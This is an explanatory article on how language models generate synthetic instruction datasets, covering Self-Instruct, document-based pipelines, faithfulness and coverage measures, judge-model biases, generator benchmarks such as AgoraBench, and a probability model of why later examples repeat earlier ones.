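# Synthetic instruction data from language models: how quality can decline as a dataset grows, and when to stop generating

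## How does a language model generate an instruction dataset?

Synthetic instruction data is a large set of requests and answers that a language model writes to train another model or itself. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. After this stage, it is good at continuing a document but bad at doing what someone asks, so developers then train it on many examples of requests with suitable answers. A model can write thousands of these examples overnight. People can write them too, but they are slow and expensive, and they tend to write the same popular kinds of task.

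An *instruction pair* is a request (a question or a task) together with the answer a model should learn to give. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model on such pairs by adjusting its parameters so that each answer becomes a more probable continuation of its request. The model that writes the pairs is the *generator*, which some papers call the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the *student*. *Seed examples* are a small set of examples, usually written by people, that show the generator what to produce. The *source* is the material used to generate the dataset, such as a collection of documents or a fixed set of seed examples.

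Whether the 50,000th pair is as useful as the 500th depends on how the pipeline produces them. Each additional pair costs very little, so it is tempting to keep generating more.

### Growing a dataset from seed tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) describe an early, widely copied design in *Self-Instruct*. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example, and put them in a pool. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that is very weak by current standards, was both the generator and the student. The loop runs as follows.

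1. A script draws eight instructions at random from the pool, six hand-written and two that the model generated earlier. It puts them in a numbered list under a line asking for a series of tasks. The list breaks off at number nine, and GPT-3 continues it as far as number fifteen at most.
2. A second prompt asks GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
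3. GPT-3 writes the answer, plus any input text the task needs. Normally the input comes first. For classification tasks the order is reversed, because GPT-3 otherwise leaned towards one label: for a task about detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
4. Simple filters throw out near-copies of existing instructions, tasks that mention images or graphs, instructions of extreme length and answers that merely repeat the input.
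5. The survivors go into the pool, where later prompts can draw on them, and the loop starts again. It ends when the pool is large enough.

The near-copy test uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. For two instructions of *m* and *n* words, *L* is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, gaps allowed. In its usual balanced form, the score is 2*L* / (*m* + *n*), which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" have six words each and share five, so they score 10/12, or 0.83. Wang and colleagues admitted a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool, so they would reject the second of these if the pool contained the first. The test takes little compute and catches near-verbatim copies, but it compares only wording, not meaning.

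The run produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples and cost about $600. Each prompt produces at most seven new instructions, so the run needed at least about 7,000 prompts, and each of the few hand-written tasks must have appeared in them about 250 times on average.

One of the paper's authors checked a random sample of 200 generated instructions, with one worked example for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the answer was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three were right in only 54%. In one failure, GPT-3 answered the instruction "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code. These figures come from a single reviewer and an old generator, so the exact rates should not transfer to current models. They are also averages over the finished dataset. Wang and colleagues did not compare early items with late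 ones, so the review cannot show whether quality fell as the pool grew.

The team tested how dataset size affects the student by fine-tuning GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes. Human raters then graded each student's responses to 252 new instructions, which the team had written to resemble what users want. The share of responses with the top grade, "valid and satisfying", was 31.0% for the smallest set, which held only the 175 seed tasks. It rose to 36.9%, then 43.7%, and reached 44.4% with the full dataset. The share increased little after about 16,000 instructions, and the last increase came from two more top grades among the 252 responses.

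On a benchmark of conventional language-processing tasks, the gains levelled off much earlier, at around hundreds of instructions, so the useful size of a dataset depends on what the test measures. When Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs but had a better model rewrite all the answers, the student's share of top grades rose ten points, to 54.4%. The last tens of thousands of instructions had added far less, which suggests that, at least for this noisy dataset, running out of new requests was not the only thing holding the score down.

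### Generating from documents

The other common design starts from existing text, such as manuals, medical records or an encyclopedia. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. A model generates questions about a document and answers them from the same text, and the resulting pairs become training data. In practice, the pipeline has a few more stages.

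Generating instructions from existing text begins with splitting the text into chunks. Meta's *Synthetic Data Kit*, an open-source tool, keeps documents under 8,000 characters whole and splits longer ones into chunks of 4,000 characters. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 200 characters so that a passage on the boundary keeps some context. The data pipeline in *INFUSER* (2026), a method for training models to reason, splits at headings first and uses finer divisions only when a section is too long. A *judge model*, a language model that scores or compares text, then drops chunks with no teaching value.

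Next, the generator receives one chunk and a request for question-answer pairs, and it often writes the questions and answers in the same call. Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), in *OCC-RAG*, asked for ten short pairs on each Wikipedia paragraph they used, with answers taken directly from the text. A worked example in Hugging Face's *Open-Source AI Cookbook* requests 25 pairs per chunk. Both quotas are fixed regardless of how much information the chunk contains, so a paragraph with three facts gets as many questions as one with thirty.

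Prompts include instructions meant to prevent obvious problems. The prompt in *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a paper about splitting documents for search systems, tells the generator to use no outside knowledge and to write pairs that are "meaningfully different", with no rephrasing. The generator may not follow these instructions. The requirement for different pairs also applies only within a single call, because the prompt contains the document text but none of the questions from previous calls.

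The pipeline then checks each pair and stores those that pass. In Meta's tool, a judge model scores each pair and the tool keeps those above a threshold. Red Hat's *Generate synthetic data*, a guide to its own pipeline, also includes a verification step for every pair. Savkin and colleagues used a judge to remove inaccurate or illogical pairs. Their final corpus holds about 3.25 million pairs, including harder questions from a separate procedure. A pipeline's *stopping rule* is the condition that ends generation. Meta's tool uses a count, and stops generating for a document once it has the number of pairs the user requested.

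Here is an invented passage to follow through these stages:

The Marlow Street baths opened in 1911. The main pool is 25 metres long and closes every February for cleaning. Children under eight must swim with an adult.

Suppose the generator's first pair is the question "When does the main pool at the Marlow Street baths close for cleaning?" and the answer "Every February." This pair is good because the question makes sense on its own, the passage supports the answer, and no earlier pair has used that fact. *Coverage* is the share of the source's content that at least one pair uses. If we count four facts in the passage (the opening year, the length, the February closure and the rule for children), coverage is now one in four.

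On a later call the generator writes the question "In which month do the Marlow Street baths shut their main pool to clean it?" with the answer "February." This pair is fine on its own, so a judge model that sees one pair at a time has no reason to reject it. But it repeats an earlier pair and adds no coverage. The word-overlap test would also miss the repetition, because the two questions have 13 and 15 words and share a sequence of only four, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.29.

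Now suppose the generator writes the question "Why must children under eight swim with an adult?" and the answer "Because the pool is two metres deep at one end." The pair is unsupported because the passage contains neither the pool's depth nor a reason for the rule, although the answer sounds reasonable and might be true of the building. A faithful answer would have been that the reason is not stated in the passage. None of the pairs so far covers the opening year or the length of the pool.

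Alimaskina and colleagues measured how often real pipelines go wrong in this way. They ran two generators from the same family, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B, on three document collections and looked for text supporting each generated item. Depending on the collection, they found support for 70.9% to 94.7% of the smaller model's items and 86.8% to 95.5% of the larger model's. Some of the smaller model's failures were malformed output, with template slots left blank in up to 13.8% of items, and the larger model eliminated those. Unsupported content fell much less, from 13.3% to 11.8% on the worst collection. Qwen3-32B also searched for the supporting text, which means it checked its own output, so I would treat the larger generator's figures as approximate.

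### What there is to check against

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports what an example states. This has a clear meaning in the document design because the source is the text. Anyone can compare a pair with its chunk, and disagreements are mostly about borderline inferences.

In Self-Instruct, the source is a set of 175 seed tasks, which show the generator what a task looks like but do not contain the answers to new tasks. The facts in those answers come from the generator's parameters. If GPT-3 writes a task about the causes of inflation and answers it incorrectly, the answer is false but not unfaithful to a seed task about rephrasing an email. The exception is a task that includes its own input. When GPT-3 writes a paragraph and then a question about it, a reviewer can check the answer against the paragraph, even though GPT-3 invented the paragraph.

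An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be false, so a perfectly faithful dataset will reproduce every error in its source. Savkin and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, followed by a question about who the first US president was. The faithful answer is "Charles de Gaulle", while "George Washington" is true but unfaithful to the passage. One small model answered "Donald Trump", which is neither faithful nor true.

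Working from documents also seems to improve factual accuracy, though the direct evidence is thin. *DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) checked 50 examples from each of several datasets against evidence from search engines. It found factual errors in 6 of the 50 answers (12%) from its own document-based set, compared with 9 (18%) and 11 (22%) from two sets that models had written from scratch. These samples are small, and the datasets came from different generators, so the documents may not explain all of the difference.

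### Three things that can decline

*Fixed-source synthesis* grows a dataset by generating more pairs from the same documents or seeds, while *source expansion* brings in new material or a different generator. People who say that quality declines under fixed-source synthesis may mean any of three things.

**Faithfulness** is a property of each pair and its source, so measuring it doesn't require training a model. An average can hide a decline. If the first 10,000 pairs are 95% faithful and the next 2,000 are only 70% faithful, the whole dataset is still about 91% faithful. The 70% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to continue, because it describes the *marginal example*, the next one to be added.

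The amount of **new content per item** depends on everything already in the dataset. The second question about the February closure would have been a good pair if it had come first. A thousand rewordings of it would all be faithful but would not increase coverage. Alimaskina and colleagues found that most coverage is gained early in a run and that later questions increasingly return to the same passages.

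**The student's score** measures a trained model on a particular test, and it doesn't follow directly from either of the others. The GPT-3 student improved greatly after training on a dataset in which nearly half the sampled items had a flaw. It later gained ten points from better answers, with no new instructions. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) report in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that correct, on-target examples mainly help a student on tasks that resemble its training data, while variety mainly helps on tasks that don't. They also report that quality and variety often trade off against each other.

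*Saturation* is the point after which further examples add little new content or little gain for the student. These can be different points. A student may stop improving on a test while half the source is still unused, because the test doesn't cover that half. A dataset may also have used every fact in its source while the student still benefits from seeing those facts reworded.

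## How is the quality of a generated dataset measured against a baseline model?

A developer can measure a generated dataset by inspecting the pairs or by training a student model on them. Inspection is quick enough to do while generation is still running. Training takes longer, but it directly tests whether the pairs are useful. Both need a *baseline* to compare against, such as human-written examples or the same model before training.

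### Measures on the data itself

The simplest measure is a human audit, in which people read a random sample of pairs and count the faulty ones, as the Self-Instruct reviewer did. A careful reader can notice almost any fault in a single pair, including faults that aren't on a checklist. But small declines are hard to detect with small samples. If the share of faithful pairs fell from 95% at the start of a run to 90% at the end, an audit of 200 pairs from each end would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Audits are even worse at finding repetition. If every pair in a dataset of 50,000 had one exact duplicate, a random sample of 200 would include both copies of any pair only about a third of the time.

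An *entailment model* is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second. It needs little enough compute to run on every pair. To test faithfulness, the pipeline supplies the source passage as the first text and the question and answer, often merged into one statement, as the second. Given the passage about the Marlow Street baths, a good entailment model should accept "The main pool closes every February" and reject the claim that children need an adult because the pool is two metres deep. Genie, a pipeline that generates from documents, filters its pairs this way. The check misses repetition, because the passage supports the second question about February as well as it supports the first. It also passes errors copied from the source, and seed-based designs often have no passage to check against.

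A judge model can look for more kinds of fault if it has a *rubric*, a written description of what each score means. In *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had judge models score answers from 1 to 5. Under their rubric for general instructions, an answer that sounds helpful but is wrong gets a 1, and a 5 requires both complete accuracy and depth. A judge can also score how difficult a question is, which an entailment model can't do. However, a judge may miss errors it would make itself, and it usually misses repetition too.

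Developers should check a judge against human labels before trusting it, and raw agreement is a poor way to do so. If 90% of pairs are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time and catches nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) compared a small judge model with human labels on 100 synthetic conversations and got a kappa of 0.61. A judge at that level is useful for spotting trends, but it makes many mistakes on individual conversations.

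Diversity scores measure the whole set instead of one pair. Most start with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The simplest score is the average distance between all pairs of texts. The *Vendi Score*, which SynAE uses, is roughly the effective number of distinct items. For *m* items, it starts from an *m* × *m* table *K* of similarities, with 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. If λ₁ to λₘ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*m*, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). Four identical texts score 1 and four unrelated texts score 4. Two pairs of identical texts, with each pair unrelated to the other, give eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, so they score 2.

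### Why one score is not enough

A higher diversity score is not always better. SynAE is a toolkit for checking synthetic test data for AI agents that use software tools. Its experiments don't involve training a student, but its measures also apply to training data. In one experiment, Wang, Maddi and colleagues hid words at random in 225 conversations about tourist attractions and had a model fill in the blanks. As the share of hidden words rose to 90%, at which point the model generated most of the text, the Vendi Score rose from 9.8 to 25.0, but the share of final outputs that closely resembled real ones fell from 100% to 24%. Another diversity measure, based on how evenly the conversations were spread over cities and types of attraction, fell from 4.26 to 2.55. A generator that drifts from its source can therefore look more diverse on one measure and less diverse on another.

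A second experiment started from a dataset with too few examples of some kinds of attraction. The quickest fix was to swap keywords, such as changing "art attractions" to "sporting attractions" in a request. This raised the combined diversity score from 0.48 to 0.65, but the share of valid examples fell from 100% to 82%. Some of the edited conversations began with a request for sporting attractions and continued with a question about museums.

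Measures of similarity to real data have the same problem. The team varied the number of real conversations in the generator's prompt from none to five and compared the output with the real set. Every simple measure improved steadily. Vocabulary overlap rose from 0.39 to 0.68, and the distance between the word-frequency distributions fell from 0.61 to 0.31. The differences in length and in average meaning shrank too.

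Adding examples didn't always improve overall quality. When every prompt contained the same examples, the mismatch in properties such as conversation length, city and type of attraction grew from 0.75 with no examples to 0.88 with five. The Vendi Score of the conversations fell from 21.8 to 9.1. The share of real outputs with a close synthetic counterpart rose from 16% to 31%, fell to 27% with three examples, and then reached 52%. Drawing new examples at random for each prompt reduced some of these problems. SynAE uses "fidelity" to mean similarity to real data, not faithfulness to a source, so a synthetic conversation can have high fidelity and still contain a false statement.

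When a dataset is generated from documents, its coverage of them should be measured separately from its diversity. A thousand varied questions about one chapter may score well on diversity even if the rest of the book goes unused. Measuring coverage requires matching each question-answer pair to the passage it was generated from.

### Performance gap recovered

None of these measures shows whether a model learns anything useful from the pairs. For that, Kim and colleagues built AgoraBench, a benchmark that trains students on data from different generators under the same conditions. Its metric is *performance gap recovered*, the student's gain over its base model as a percentage of the gain made by a reference model:

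performance gap recovered = (student − base) / (reference − base) × 100

Suppose the base model scores 40 on a test, the student scores 46 and the reference model scores 52. The student has gained 6 of the 12 points between the base and the reference, so it has recovered 50% of the gap. A percentage above 100% means that the student beat the reference, and a negative percentage means that it did worse than the base. When the gap is small, the percentage is very sensitive to small changes in the student's score. If the base scored 50 and the reference 52, one point on the test would change the result by 50 percentage points.

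AgoraBench used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference, which is the same model after Meta's own instruction training on what was reportedly more than 10 million examples. Six generators each produced 10,000 examples in each of nine settings, which combined three subjects (math, code and general instructions) with three tasks (writing new pairs, answering existing requests, and improving existing pairs). Kim and colleagues did not filter the data, and they trained 99 students in total, including some for side experiments.

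The table compares each generator's own average score on standard benchmarks with the results of its students.

| Generator | Own benchmark average | Gap recovered, new pairs | Gap recovered, all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 25.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 24.9% | 14.1% |
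| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 22.8% | 15.9% |

GPT-4o was the best generator overall and by far the best at writing new pairs. But a model's problem-solving skill did not predict the quality of the training data it generated. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, solved far more problems than Llama-3.1-8B but produced worse training data on average. With only six generators, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so problem-solving skill may still matter.

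Judge scores could be misleading too. GPT-4o gave the answers in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's newly written coding pairs an average of 4.0 out of 5, and those in Llama-3.1-8B's pairs 2.5. But the student trained on Claude's pairs recovered 23.4% of the gap, while the one trained on Llama's recovered 55.7%. Kim and colleagues also found that a combination of measures, including answer quality, difficulty and diversity, explained about a third of the variation in student gains.

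Some of the scores were negative. Math pairs that Llama-3.1-70B had tried to improve scored −21.8%, and code that GPT-4o had tried to improve scored −8.8%. The base model was tested with worked examples in its prompt, because it could not do the tasks without them, but the students were tested without any. A negative score therefore means that training on the data worked less well than showing the base model a few examples. This is a poor result for the data, but it doesn't prove that the student lost any ability.

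The scores for new pairs also partly reflect human-written data, because the students in those settings trained on the seed examples as well as the generated ones. In math, there were 14,856 seed examples and only 10,000 generated ones. All six generators had the same seeds, so the comparison between them is fair, but the percentages don't show how much the generated pairs improved the students beyond what training on the seeds alone would have done. The right baseline for measuring that is a student trained only on the seeds, which Self-Instruct included.

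### Newer comparisons of generators

The AgoraBench generators date from 2024, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) reused the metric with ten generators in six languages. Each generator wrote about 10,500 pairs per language, and they repeated the generation three times to see how much the results varied by chance. They trained 240 student models in all. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B as the base and an instruction-trained version of it as the reference.

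The final ranking combines the students' performance gap recovered with measures of the data itself, such as diversity and fluency. Gemma 3 27B came first and Aya Expanse 32B a close second. Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice the size of either, came ninth. Neither a generator's size nor its own benchmark scores significantly predicted its result, which is consistent with AgoraBench's findings.

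The best generator also depended partly on the student. When Miranda and colleagues repeated the comparison with other base models, the rank correlations between the orderings of generators ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. For three of the four base models, one of the top two generators came from the same family as the student. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose models were weak generators throughout.

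Measures of the data predicted student performance better here than in AgoraBench, explaining about 66% of the variation in held-out results. But those results came from the same ten generators and six languages, so I expect the predictions to be worse for a new generator. The study is also about multilingual data, and its generators are well behind today's best models. Generator size has now proved a poor guide in two quite different settings, but this finding might not extend to current frontier models.

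### What other baselines can show

A **reference model's answers** are the usual baseline for open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer. The student and the reference model respond to the same prompts, and a judge picks the better response to each. The student's *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its response. Kim and colleagues scored their instruction-following students on two such benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. A win rate of 50% means the judge picked each model equally often, but both models could still be wrong on most prompts. The win rate also depends on the choice of judge, and any bias in the judge also affects performance gap recovered.

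Comparing generated items with **human-written items** of the same kind can show whether the generated ones look as good. An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, started with 1,071 multiple-choice math questions from the official question bank for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. For each question, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a new one from a related textbook passage, meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. The same two models then scored the SAT questions and both generated sets on 24 criteria, without labels showing each question's source.

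One study used an *equivalence test*, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two sets are the same. To pass on a criterion, the sets had to be demonstrably within 0.2 standard deviations of each other. They passed on only 9 to 12 of the 24 criteria, depending on the judge and the method of comparison.

Both judges gave the generated questions slightly higher average scores than the real SAT questions. The Gemini judge gave the SAT questions 4.80 out of 5, and the two generated sets 4.89 and 4.82. The GPT judge gave the SAT questions 4.64, and the generated sets 4.68 and 4.66. A failed criterion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generated questions were worse, because a criterion could also fail if they scored higher or if the two generated sets differed from each other. Part of the difference arose because some SAT questions had lost their graphs when An extracted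 the text, and the Gemini judge marked them down for referring to missing material. However, both judges scored the generated questions lower on whether they tested the intended skill.

Switching judges changed the average scores by 0.16 to 0.21 points, more than any of the gaps between the real and generated sets. There were no human raters, and both judges scored some of their own work. Human-written questions are a good baseline in principle, but this study mostly shows how much the result depends on the judge. It also measures only how judges rate the questions. To find out whether generated questions are as useful for training as human-written ones, a developer would have to train a separate student model on an equal number of each.

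Comparison with the **untrained base model** shows whether training on the data helped at all, which is the minimum a dataset should achieve. A gain over this baseline may overstate the dataset's quality, because some of the improvement may come from learning what an answer should look like, which a few hundred examples of almost any decent quality might teach.

The **base model with the source in its prompt** is a more demanding baseline for document-based datasets. A model that has never seen the Marlow Street passage can't know when the pool closes, but it can read the answer if the passage is in the prompt. Suppose the base model answers 10% of questions about a set of documents correctly from memory and 80% with the right passage in its prompt. A student trained on pairs from those documents answers 60% correctly without the passage. The student has recovered 50 of the 70 points between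 the base model's two scores, or 71%. Training has taught it much of the content, but having the passage in the prompt still works better. Without this baseline, the rise from 10% to 60% would look like a complete success. If the student also has the passage in its prompt, the test measures how well it reads instead of what it learned from training.

### Biases of judge models

Judges affect several of these measurements, so their biases matter. The easiest to test for is *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models across about 541,000 judgments. Many of the newer models had little position bias, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. It also gave almost exactly the same verdicts in repeated tests, so a judge's consistency is not evidence that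 it is unbiased. The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders.

Judges also vary greatly in accuracy. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult items with objectively correct labels, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time (kappa 0.31), while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 96% of the time (kappa 0.88). The gap between them was much smaller on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences as its standard. Someone who chooses a judge by its MT-Bench results alone could easily miss that it is weak at spotting wrong answers.

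Early judge models were well known for *length bias*, a preference for longer answers regardless of their content, but recent evidence is mixed. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found that judge models favoured longer responses by 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for human judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions of the same answers and found that some judges preferred the longer version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

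These results may not conflict. Norman and colleagues measured ordinary differences in length under a single set of instructions, and they warn against generalizing from that set. Deliberate padding is a harsher test and is probably closer to what happens when a generator becomes wordier. I would test the particular judge on padded answers before relying on it.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may really be better. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer made little difference, and removing the rubric left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges. Judges favoured answers from other models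 in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

Earlier estimates of self-preference were probably too high, though. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance, and simple tests count this as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers with a control for this uncertainty. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias probably remains, but its size is unclear.

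Judges may also favour models that behave like them, according to evidence cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). A student trained on a generator's answers tends to resemble that generator, so using the generator as the judge may inflate the student's win rate. A judge from an unrelated model family avoids the most obvious version of this problem.

A constant bias matters less for measuring decline. If the same judge overrates every pair by half a point, the difference between early and late pairs is still correct. A bias can distort that difference when it changes with the pairs. If answers get longer as a run goes on, the scores from a judge that overrates long answers may stay steady while the content gets worse.

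### Keeping dataset size under control

Comparing datasets that differ in both generator and size can help a buyer choose between them, but it can't show whether quality declines as a dataset grows. At 10,000 examples each, GPT-4o's new pairs beat GPT-4o mini's in all three AgoraBench subjects. In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 50,000 pairs. Student models trained on those did better in math and general instructions than those trained on GPT-4o's 10,000, and the larger set still cost 3.4 times less. This result doesn't show that GPT-4o mini writes better pairs, because the size changed along with the generator. For the same reason, if a large dataset lost to a small one from another generator, that wouldn't show that generating more pairs had done harm.

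Researchers comparing methods therefore usually hold the size fixed. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, gave each method the same number of generated samples. They found that choosing what to generate next according to the student model's current state beat generating everything in advance. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) also kept the requests identical, so that only the answers differed. Because such designs never vary the size, they can show which method is better at a given size but not whether the next 10,000 pairs would help.

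Studying decline requires the opposite design, in which only the number of pairs changes and the generator, source, prompts, filters, student and test stay the same. The result is a curve of the student's score against dataset size. However, a larger set may help partly because the student trains for longer. Kim and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, so a set of 10,000 gave 50,000 training examples and a set of 50,000 gave 250,000. One control is to train on the small set for more passes until the totals match.

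A curve may flatten because the late pairs are faulty or because they are good but repeat earlier ones. Training three students can help to separate these explanations: one on the first 10,000 pairs, one on the last 10,000 and one on both. If the first two students perform equally well and the third does no better, repetition is the likely cause. If the student trained on the late pairs is clearly worse than the one trained on the early pairs, the late pairs may be less accurate or may cover less of the material on the test. An audit of both groups of pairs can help to tell which.

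Measures computed on the data itself can also depend on the dataset's size. The Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, can't exceed the number of items, so a larger dataset has a higher maximum score. Comparing equal-sized samples from the beginning and end of a run avoids this problem.

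## Why do later examples repeat what earlier ones covered?

A generator usually writes each example without access to earlier ones, and it draws on some parts of its source much more often than others. Early in a run, almost everything it writes is new. Later, the passages it uses most often already have examples, so most new examples cover them again. This happens even if the generator works as well at the end of the run as at the start.

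### Which parts of a document attract questions

Alimaskina and colleagues studied this by tracing generated items back to the text that supports them. Their three collections were a single machine-learning paper about a method called Cartridges, the long clinical records of ten patients from the LongHealth benchmark, and sixteen research papers from the QASPER benchmark. For each item, the generator received a random stretch of text and one of five types of prompt. These asked for a factual question, a summary, a conversion of the text into a format such as JSON, a practical use of the information, or a creative discussion.

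Qwen3-32B then picked the shortest exact quotations that supported each item, up to three per item. Coverage here is the share of the text inside those quotations. The team checked a sample of these judgments by hand and with a second model, GPT-5.5.

| Collection | Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | Items generated | Text covered by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridges paper | 20,001 | about 4,000 | 93.0–94.2% |
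| LongHealth | 113,594 | about 65,000 | 75.5–86.4% |
| QASPER | 98,017 | about 65,000 | 78.4–81.6% |

Coverage rose steeply at first and then flattened in every collection, with both generators tested. The two longer collections ended with lower coverage even though they received about three times as many items per token. This may be partly because longer chunks give the generator more text to choose from. Some uncovered text may not be a missed fact, because only the shortest supporting quotation counts as covered. A linking phrase, for example, can stay uncovered however many questions the generator writes.

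The items used the covered text very unevenly. Within the output of a single type of prompt, much of the text was used by either no items or at least five. A student model trained on such a dataset trains repeatedly on some passages and never on others.

Mixing prompt types raised total coverage, but different types often used the same passages. Alimaskina and colleagues measured this with the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the amount of text both types used divided by the amount either used. It averaged 0.55 to 0.68 across pairs of types on the Cartridges paper and about 0.39 to 0.46 on the longer collections.

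Some overlap is inevitable when each type covers a lot of text, but chance can't explain all of it. Two types that each covered a random 75% of the Cartridges paper would have an overlap of 0.6, and five such types would together cover 99.9% of it. The five real types together covered about 94%, so they must have missed some of the same text.

The unsupported and malformed items mentioned earlier add no coverage. Their shares varied greatly between collections.

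| Generator | Collection | Supported | Unsupported | Blank slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Cartridges paper | 70.9% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | LongHealth | 74.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | QASPER | 94.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Cartridges paper | 86.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | LongHealth | 88.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | QASPER | 95.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, probably because the checking model gave no usable verdict on the rest. These are totals for whole runs, so they can't show whether unsupported items became more common as a run went on.

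Layout seems to affect which passages get questions. When Qwen3-4B generated the items, 68% to 90% of the source passages contained dense numbers, depending on the type of prompt, and 67% to 85% contained markup. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because technical papers are full of numbers and markup, and a random passage might contain them nearly as often.

Two experiments give better evidence. In the first, the team chose a short, unremarkable paragraph in each chunk of the Cartridges paper and added a banner above it labelling it the most important passage. The share of questions that used the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content was the same. In the second, they scattered copies of an HTML-like fragment through the documents, like the ones a bad web scrape leaves behind. Averaged over six generators, 53% to 85% of the generated questions were about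 the fragment, depending on the collection. A pipeline that cleans its documents badly could therefore produce mostly questions about leftover markup.

The team also tried a source with no prose, a table of 600 cells. Qwen3-32B wrote 5,000 questions with each type of prompt. The factual prompt covered 504 cells, and its coverage was still rising at the end. The summary prompt covered 385. The reformatting prompt covered 187, after which the model kept reformatting the same three columns. The practical-use prompt covered 19 cells and the creative prompt none. For each of the other four prompts, about half or more of the questions had no support in the table, including 90.4% of those from the creative prompt. So adding types of prompt that don't suit the source can waste generated questions.

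### How coverage grows with each example

A simple probability model explains most of this pattern. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Does Generating More Help?* to predict how a student improves as its dataset grows, but it is easiest to understand when applied to facts in a document.

Suppose that each new example, or *draw*, has a probability *q*(*f*) of using fact *f*. One draw misses the fact with probability 1 − *q*(*f*). If the draws are independent, the probability that *r* draws all miss it is

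(1 − *q*(*f*))^*r*

Adding this up over all the facts gives the expected number still missing.

Suppose a document has 100 facts. Ten are salient, and each has a 20% chance of appearing in any given example (*q* = 0.2). The other 90 are obscure, with a 1% chance each (*q* = 0.01). The first example uses 2.9 facts on average, all of them new.

| Examples so far | Salient facts covered | Obscure facts covered | Total covered | New facts expected from the next example |
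|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 of 10 | 8.6 of 90 | 17.5 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 10.0 of 10 | 57.1 of 90 | 67.1 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 10.0 of 10 | 89.4 of 90 | 99.4 | 0.006 |

After 100 examples, each salient fact has appeared about 20 times, while 33 obscure facts haven't appeared yet. Alimaskina and colleagues found the same mixture of overused and unused text. The next 400 examples cover nearly all of the missing facts but also repeat each salient fact about 80 more times. After 500 examples, the generator needs about 170 more to cover one new fact.

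Most of the repetition occurs because the generator picks some facts more often than others. If it used the same 2.9 facts per example but picked them evenly, every fact would have *q* = 0.029, and 100 examples would cover about 95 facts instead of 67. Similarly, if each of the 5,000 factual questions had used one cell chosen at random from the 600-cell table, the expected number of cells missed would be 600 × (599/600)^5000, or about 0.14, but the actual run missed 96.

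In the worked example, once the salient facts are covered, every 69 further examples halve the number of facts still missing. With a real source, each halving is likely to take more examples than the last, because some facts are much more obscure than others. After *r* draws, facts with *q* well above 1/*r* have almost certainly appeared, and those with *q* well below 1/*r* probably haven't. So the number still missing depends on how many facts have a *q* close to zero.

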